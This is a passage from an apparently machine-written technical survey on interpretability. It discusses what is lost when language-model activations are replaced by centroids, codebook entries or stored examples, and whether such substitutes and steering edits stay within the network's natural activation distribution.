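Shafran and colleagues' reconstruction test covers only error in the vector, so it doesn't reveal what their centroids would cost in next-token loss. The closest measurement comes from Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*. They trained a language model whose final activation z has two parts:

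z = Σ aᵢ pᵢ + r

The vectors pᵢ are prototypes. Training pulls them towards groups of similar activations, and Ley and colleagues treat each one as a cluster centroid. The weight aᵢ is the cosine similarity between z and the prototype, and only the few most similar prototypes are active. The residual r holds whatever they leave out, and the model uses it too. Deleting r therefore shows how much the model loses when only the centroids remain.

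The model in this test had 124 million parameters and 1,024 prototypes, and was trained on simple children's stories. The last column below converts the loss into perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss. With r in place, perplexity was about 3.5 in every case.

| Active prototypes | Share left in r | Rise in loss without r | Perplexity without r |
|---|---|---|---|
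| 8 | 16.0% | 0.951 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 14.7% | 0.636 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 13.0% | 0.364 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 11.8% | 0.196 | 4.2 |

Increasing the number of active prototypes from 8 to 64 reduced the residual's share of the vector by only about a quarter, but it reduced the damage from deleting the residual by almost 80%. The last few per cent of the vector evidently contained much of the information the model needed to choose between plausible words.

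A larger list of prototypes helped much less. With 16 active, quadrupling the list to 4,096 reduced the rise in loss from 0.636 to 0.569. Counting possible selections explains the difference. Quadrupling the list raises the capacity from 116 to 148 bits, whereas quadrupling the number of active prototypes raises it to 341. (These counts ignore the weights aᵢ, which carry further information.)

Deleting the prototypes and keeping r did far more harm, raising the loss by about 8. Ley and colleagues conclude that the prototypes account for most of the prediction. But comparing a poor substitute with such a drastic deletion can make it look good. If the model without prototypes is scored as 0%, the 16 prototypes recover 92% of the loss, even though using them nearly doubles the perplexity.

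Replacing an activation with one centroid in an ordinary network would probably do more damage at the same site, because the replacement is a single vector instead of a weighted mixture of 16 and the network has not been trained to pull its activations towards centroids. If the replacement were made at an earlier layer, attention could repair some of this damage.

### Frozen and retrained networks

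Tamkin and colleagues' ablation experiments show how much of the damage from replacing activations with codes a network can avoid by adapting. In two variants, they froze the original network instead of retraining it and trained only the codes, either to reconstruct the activations or to predict the next token. The reconstruction variant is the closest to putting centroids into an ordinary network. All the models below have codebooks on the attention heads.

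| Training | Wikipedia, next-token accuracy | Children's stories, next-token accuracy | Number language, valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.52% | 59.27% | 96.77% |
| Network retrained with codebooks | 46.16% | 57.91% | 96.39% |
| Frozen network, codes trained to predict | 31.22% | 47.08% | 58.48% |
| Frozen network, codes trained to reconstruct | 28.35% | 51.73% | 43.44% |

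On Wikipedia text, the frozen network lost 22 percentage points with reconstruction codes, and retraining recovered about 80% of that loss. The codebooks had the same capacity in both cases, so the retrained network must have learned to put the information it needed into a form the codes could carry, or to send it through the continuous parts of the network instead.

The 22-point loss comes from using codebooks on all 384 attention heads at once, where each layer receives the errors of the layers below it. A single replacement would do much less harm. Depth may also explain why the one-layer story model lost less accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.22% before any further training on the stories, and freezing it and adding reconstruction codes lowered that by only 4.5 points.

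Codes trained to predict the next token did worse on the stories than codes trained only to reconstruct activations, even though their training goal was more relevant. The training probably went badly. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not tune each variant thoroughly, and better-trained codes might narrow the gap between frozen and retrained networks.

Ley and colleagues found a similar difference in a separate test. They trained SAEs on the final activations of an ordinary model and a model trained with prototypes, then replaced the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. Loss rose by 0.470 in the ordinary model and 0.262 in the prototype model, so the ordinary model's activations were harder to replace with a sparse approximation. The gap in loss was much smaller than the ninefold gap in relative squared error (0.351 against 0.038).

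Prototypes attached to an ordinary model after training accounted for 60–72% of the support for the correct next token, compared with 94% in a model trained with prototypes from the start. Ordinary networks therefore have some of this cluster structure, but much of the clean clustering in codebook and prototype networks comes from training with codes or prototypes.

### What speech units keep

Researchers can't tell from a fall in accuracy alone which information was lost. This is easier to find out with speech, because they can label the sound being spoken at each moment. Speech models turn a recording into a sequence of activations, and researchers often replace each activation with the number of its k-means cluster, called a unit. A language model can then be trained on the units as if they were text.

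Phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI) measures how much a unit reveals about the phone, the individual speech sound:

PNMI = [H(phone) − H(phone | unit)] / H(phone)

H(phone) is the uncertainty about the phone before seeing the unit, and H(phone | unit) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. A score of 1 means the unit always identifies the phone. In *SpidR* (2025), 256 units from the speech model HuBERT scored 0.637 and 256 from WavLM scored 0.667, so about a third of the uncertainty about the phone remained.

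Lack of capacity can't explain this. A choice among 256 units can carry up to 8 bits, while identifying one of English's roughly 40 phones takes at most 5.3 bits. K-means groups activations by distance, regardless of what causes it, so some of those 8 bits presumably encode other properties of the sound, such as the speaker's voice or the neighbouring phones.

Training also affects which properties the codes capture. *DQ-Data2vec* (2025) used multilingual speech to train one codebook for phones and another for languages. The language codes, learned without language labels, removed 34% of the uncertainty about which language was spoken.

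However, PNMI doesn't measure everything a later model needs. Two sets of units can contain equal information about individual sounds but differ in how well they preserve whole words. *SpidR* lists another set of units with a PNMI of 0.636, almost the same as HuBERT's. Language models trained on that set told real spoken words from invented ones with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for those trained on HuBERT's units.

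### Which features survive in a language model's centroids

Shafran and colleagues tested where features are stored by restricting which parts of an activation an edit could use. They fitted small MFAs to the benchmark's prompts and trained a mask to select the components that carried a feature. The edit then gave those components the values they had on another input. The mask could choose both centroids and local directions in one version, but only centroids in the other.

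Three of the tests came from RAVEL and concerned a city's continent, language and country. The fourth used multiple-choice questions. To answer these, a model has to keep track of the position of the correct option, such as "third in the list", before it produces the matching letter. The edit should transfer this pointer from one question to another. The scores are for Gemma-2-2B:

| Feature | Centroids and local directions | Centroids only |
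|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7% | 86% |
| Language | 64.0% | 64% |
| Country | 60.0% | 59% |
| Position of the answer | 80.2% | 39% |

Centroids alone matched the full MFA on the city features but were nearly useless for the pointer. Their 39% score on the pointer is about what the full MFA achieved in Gemma's first 17 layers, before its score jumped from 36% to 80% at the next layer. The pointer must have been almost entirely in the offset, so replacing an activation with its centroid would erase it.

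The city results are weaker than they look because an edit that does nothing scores close to 50% on RAVEL. The continent result is strong, but the language and country scores are only moderately above 50%, and the centroids preserved limited control over those two features.

Shafran and colleagues also fitted a model with a single region and the same number of directions as the MFA, and it did as well on RAVEL. The RAVEL results therefore don't show that continent, language and country are regions. These features evidently differ so broadly between cities that either a set of centroids or a few global directions can capture them.

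On the multiple-choice questions, the single-region model scored 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the full MFA. Shafran and colleagues take this gap as evidence that complex features need local directions. If so, the pointer's meaning would depend on the region, and a shift that moved an offset to another cluster could change that meaning. But principal component analysis, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, so the single-region model may have had too few directions. In that case, an ordinary shift could preserve the pointer, since it leaves the offset unchanged.

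Centroids are also likely to hold information about which token is being processed. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared GPT-2 small's activations on full prompts with its activations on only the last few tokens. Measured by cosine similarity, the last three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation at every layer. All activations share a large component that inflates these similarities, but a second experiment supports the conclusion. They stored a vector for each token in the vocabulary and added the current token's vector to an SAE's reconstruction. The table shows how much the next-token loss in Pythia 1.4B rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

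| Layer | Ordinary SAE | SAE with token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

A stored token vector is much like the centroid of a cluster that contains one token in many contexts. It removed 41% of the extra loss at layer 12 but only 22% at layer 20, which fits the idea that later layers depend more on the rest of the text. Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs only briefly, so the sizes of the gains are provisional. The result suggests that the centroid of a narrow, token-based cluster in Gemma would keep the word but lose much of its meaning in context.

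Some clusters separate uses of the same word by context. In Garg and colleagues' film-review experiment, "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and a different code in a positive one. Between 28% and 76% of content words were split this way, depending on the model and dataset. But RoBERTa's codes for film reviews only partly captured whether a review was positive or negative. In a typical code, 69% of the words came from the type of review more common in that code, compared with 50% expected by chance.

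K-means minimises squared distance, so it tends to preserve large differences between activations. Differences in topic, language and the current word are likely to be preserved, since they affect many dimensions or recur in many inputs. A pointer to the third answer may matter just as much to the output, but if it changes the activation only slightly, inputs with different pointers fall into the same cluster and the centroid averages them together. Adding clusters would separate these inputs only if the pointer were among the largest remaining differences.

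## Whether a substituted activation is one the network would produce

A substitute can also do harm by adding something real inputs would not produce, because later layers were not trained to handle such vectors sensibly. Researchers often prefer replacement for this reason. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours means and activations from other inputs over zeros or random noise because they keep a model closer to its usual states. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers activations from other inputs to means because real activations are more likely to preserve peculiarities such as a few extremely large values. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), which uses means, acknowledges the concern that a mean may itself be unlike anything the network normally computes.

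Whether the network would produce a substituted activation matters more for explaining the network than for steering it. Someone steering a chatbot needs good output, and an unnatural internal state that produces it does no harm. But if replacing an activation changes "is" to "are", the change is evidence about how the network handles grammar only if the edit works through the mechanism the network uses on ordinary text.

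Most edits are unlikely to match a natural activation exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that an activation shifted by a difference in means almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift has essentially no chance of landing on one. The theorem does not cover centroids, but the same argument presumably applies to most of them. However, an activation that differs from a natural one by only a billionth still counts as unreachable, so in practice the distance from natural activations and the response of later layers matter more than an exact match.

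### Stored examples in the wrong context

A stored example passes even the exact test at the position where it is inserted, but the activations around it come from a different input. Mishra and colleagues proved a related result for steering vectors chosen to make one activation exactly match another prompt's. The match almost surely fails at the next token, because the activation there also depends on earlier tokens.

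In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a substituted activation can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. The false information may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the network computed elsewhere. For example, if a text describes the Eiffel Tower, replacing the activation for Paris with one for Tokyo creates a conflict that may never have occurred in training.

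To measure spoofing, Li and Janson used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output on every input. Because the constant is the same for every input, it removes all the information the component's output carried about the input. Any additional damage from another substitute that is unrelated to the input must therefore come from spoofing.

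The experiments replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The table converts the results for the median component into multiples of the damage from replacing its output with the best constant.

| Substitute | Relative damage |
|---|---|
| Best constant | 1.0 |
| Activation from the same sentence with other names | 1.1 |
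| Mean activation | 3.0 |
| Activation from a random sentence of the same kind | 5.6 |
| Zeros | 9.0 |

A random exemplar did nearly twice as much damage as the mean, even though every exemplar is a real activation. This roughly fits the earlier calculation that the average squared distance from the ideal is twice as large for a random donor as for a centroid. The donor sentences in this test were all of the same kind, so donors from unrelated text would probably do more damage.

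The mean also did considerable damage, about two thirds of it through spoofing rather than lost information. The matched donor did well partly because it shared most of the original sentence and so deleted less. These results concern the outputs of single components, which were replaced to remove information rather than to install a feature. Still, they show that a real activation is not automatically a safe substitute.

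### Why a centroid is an untypical point

In one dimension, most members of a Gaussian cluster lie near its mean. In many dimensions, almost none do. Suppose that a cluster has 100 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The squared distance of a member from the centroid is the sum of 100 squared offsets:

‖r‖² = r₁² + r₂² + … + r₁₀₀²

Each term averages 1, so the sum averages 100 and the distance, which is its square root, is about 10. The sum has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14, which gives the distance a standard deviation of about 0.7. Roughly 95% of members are between 8.6 and 11.4 units from the centroid, and fewer than one in a trillion are within 5 units.

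The centroid is still the point of highest probability density, but there is far less space near it than 10 units away.

This result depends on how many directions share the variance. If all the variance lay in one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, the average squared distance from the centroid would still be 100, but 38% of members would lie within 5 units of it. Real clusters seem closer to the case where many directions share the variance, since the ten local directions in Shafran and colleagues' clusters accounted for less than half of the squared offset.

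Two members of the 100-dimensional cluster are typically √200, or about 14.1, units apart, so the centroid is closer to each member than the members are to one another. A test that measures distance to the nearest natural activation would score the centroid as more natural than a real member, even though no member lies near it.

Normalisation layers rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so a centroid ends up the same length as the members of its cluster. But rescaling can't restore the offset that the centroid lacks. Suppose the centroid is 10 units from zero and a typical member is 10 units from the centroid. Offsets are mostly at right angles to the centroid, so a typical member is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 units long. After rescaling, the part that all members share is 41% stronger in the centroid than in a typical member, and the centroid still points about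 45° away from each of them.

If the centroid were 30 units long, these differences would shrink to 5% and 18°. Real activations share a large common component, so the angle may often be small. But a small angle is only weak evidence that the network would produce the centroid, because the centroid would still lack the whole offset.

Normalisation changes only what each layer reads, so the residual stream keeps the centroid's shorter length and later updates are larger relative to the stream than usual. Length can also carry information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues on neurons that make a model less certain by writing in directions that barely affect the choice of token. This makes the activation longer, so normalisation scales down everything else. A late replacement that removed this contribution could make the model overconfident.

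The same paper reports that its edits to Gemma 3, which included steering, patching and replacement with a mean, stayed within the natural distribution of activations. Its prompts followed a fixed template, and the edits were at fixed tokens, such as the line break after an answer. Activations at those tokens may have varied so little that their mean was close to all of them.

A centroid can also be atypical simply because its cluster is curved. If activations for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, their mean would be at the centre and would not represent any day. Smaller clusters reduce this problem, since the centroid of an arc covering a seventh of the circle lies only 3% of the radius inside the arc.

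### New combinations of codes and coordinates

In a network trained with a codebook, each code is a normal value at its site. If only one code is active there, replacing it with another gives the next layer a value it has received before. If eight codes are active, replacing one may create a new combination. Likewise, if two attention heads always select codes for the same topic, changing the code in only one head creates a pair that never occurred in training.

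Grant and colleagues proved a general version of this point for patches that copy some coordinates of an activation and leave the rest unchanged. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, the donor is (1, 0) and the recipient is (0, 1). Copying the donor's first coordinate into the recipient gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √2.

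They also proved that a set of activations is safe from every such mixture only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A safe convex set must therefore be a box aligned with the axes. Likewise, swapping codes freely is safe only if every combination of codes occurs naturally.

The proof shows only that some mixtures leave the natural set. If the donor and recipient are random points in the disc, about 9% of the mixtures fall outside it. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian cluster above, the coordinates are independent, so a mixture of two members is as typical as either. Mixtures can leave the natural set when coordinates depend on each other, as they generally do in a trained network.

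Giglemiani and colleagues carefully imitated real activations by combining SAE features, but even these imitations lacked the plateaus of real activations. A new combination of familiar parts may therefore not behave like a natural activation.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three kinds of edit move activations from the natural distribution. They tested difference-in-means vectors and SAE reconstructions in Llama 3 8B, and a form of distributed alignment search (DAS), which copies a learned subspace, in an earlier Llama model. Their main measure was earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of points would have to move to become the other. With all three methods, the edited activations diverged from natural ones more than matched sets of natural activations did from each other. This was true even of difference-in-means vectors,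 although adding one leaves the offset intact. Grant and colleagues did not test centroid replacement.

They argue that divergence is harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. If a later layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the product. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the edit doesn't change that sign.

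Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units, where a total above zero means class A. Two natural inputs belong to A and two to B. The next table shows their results for stored members of A and for members of B shifted by the difference in means. The centroid row comes from applying the same weights to the mean of A.

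| Activation after the edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored example A1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stored example A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Centroid of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift makes the network classify both members of B as A, but for B1 it does so only by activating unit 3, which no natural input activates. The network doesn't classify the centroid as A, because units 1 and 2 each detect one member of A and the point halfway between those members exceeds neither unit's threshold. Only the stored examples always produce class A through units that natural inputs activate. This network is artificial and tiny, so it shows what can go wrong with a shift or a centroid but not how often.

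A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network still classifies the edited input B1 as A in some contexts, but in others it classifies B1 as a third class, C, even though no natural input would be classified as C there.

Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by training DAS to produce activations close to natural activations that have the intended features. On an artificial task, this cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. Across 30 training runs, DAS subspaces with more divergence transferred less well to new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

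### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The main tasks were subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

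A planted unit computes

output = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit was therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers did not change. After each successful edit, they switched the planted units off and repeated the run. If the answer flipped back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

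They then tested whether distance from natural activations at the edited site could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each distance measure by the chance that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more unusual than a genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activations and distance from their local plane scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. On the agreement task, neither measure scored above 0.62. A distance that accounts for how widely activations vary in each direction scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

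Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it had in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much support for the answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

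Training an edit to succeed can make the problem worse. When DAS was trained in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how a subspace patch can produce an activation that the network normally wouldn't. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation varies between inputs but later layers ignore it, while the second affects the output but is always 0. If the recipient is (0, 0) and the donor is (2, 0), copying the donor's component along the diagonal between the two coordinates gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never normally takes, so the output changes even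 though the donor and recipient differed only in the coordinate that later layers ignore.

The most relevant comparison for choosing between replacement and addition is between whole-activation patches and difference-in-means shifts. Liu and Chen used both but do not report separate rates for the two in models with planted pathways. In unmodified models, none of the successful whole-activation patches relied heavily on later neurons outside their normal ranges. At most 0.2% of successful shifts did, even though some shifts were five times the full difference in means.

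This result is reassuring for both methods, but it has limits. The donor and recipient prompts differed only in the feature being changed, so the copied activations fitted their new context unusually well. The same check caught 80–94% of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unnatural. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final token.

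A range check can miss unnatural combinations of normal values, which is particularly relevant to centroids, a case Liu and Chen did not test. Each coordinate of a centroid lies between the lowest and highest values among the cluster's members, so only the combination of values can be unnatural. That combination might still push later neurons outside their normal ranges, but a range check could easily miss it.

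The one exception was unmodified Qwen, where Liu and Chen restricted DAS to directions outside both the main direction it had found before and the direction of greatest variance. On agreement, 49 of DAS's 154 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. These successes may have used the wrong mechanism, but no one can check by switching off the pathways, because they weren't planted.

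### Unnatural states and the quality of the output

For control, a hidden pathway matters only if it makes the output worse or less reliable. *Why Steering Works* (2026) simply assumes that output becomes less valid as steering moves an activation away from natural ones. Two experiments support a version of this for straight-line edits:

- *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving activations along a curve fitted to natural ones gave outputs that resembled ordinary answers. Moving them in a straight line gave less natural outputs.
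- *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions from one average value to another. A straight line between two centroids produced predictions unlike the intended distribution, while a curve through the natural activations stayed much closer to it.

Interpolation towards a centroid also follows a straight line. If natural activations lie along a curve between the starting point and the centroid, stopping partway could produce a less natural activation than going all the way, even though it preserves more of the original.

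In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair activations after steering. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, on a billion activations from a Llama model. They then mixed each steered activation half and half with random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise. In Llama 8B, this made text steered with SAE features more fluent at the same strength of the target concept. Since the repair improved the output, some of the original damage probably came from unnatural activations.

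Luo and colleagues also found that SAE reconstructions were less natural than activations the diffusion model generated from pure noise. They measured how much the distribution of each differed from that of real activations in Llama 1B. The reconstructions scored 1.99 and the best generated activations 0.53, while two sets of real activations scored 0.22 when compared with each other.

The same repair could give a centroid a plausible offset, but the diffusion model would generate that offset rather than recover the original one, so the original context would still be missing. The repair also couldn't fix a badly chosen exemplar, because the diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, and an exemplar is a natural activation on its own.

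A network with discrete codes may do some of this repair by itself. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries in a sparse code. If steering adds something unnatural, later layers can drop it when they select their own strongest entries. In the paper's tests, this transformer's concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering became stronger. These results fit the proposed explanation, although the two networks differ in training as well as in how they filter activations.
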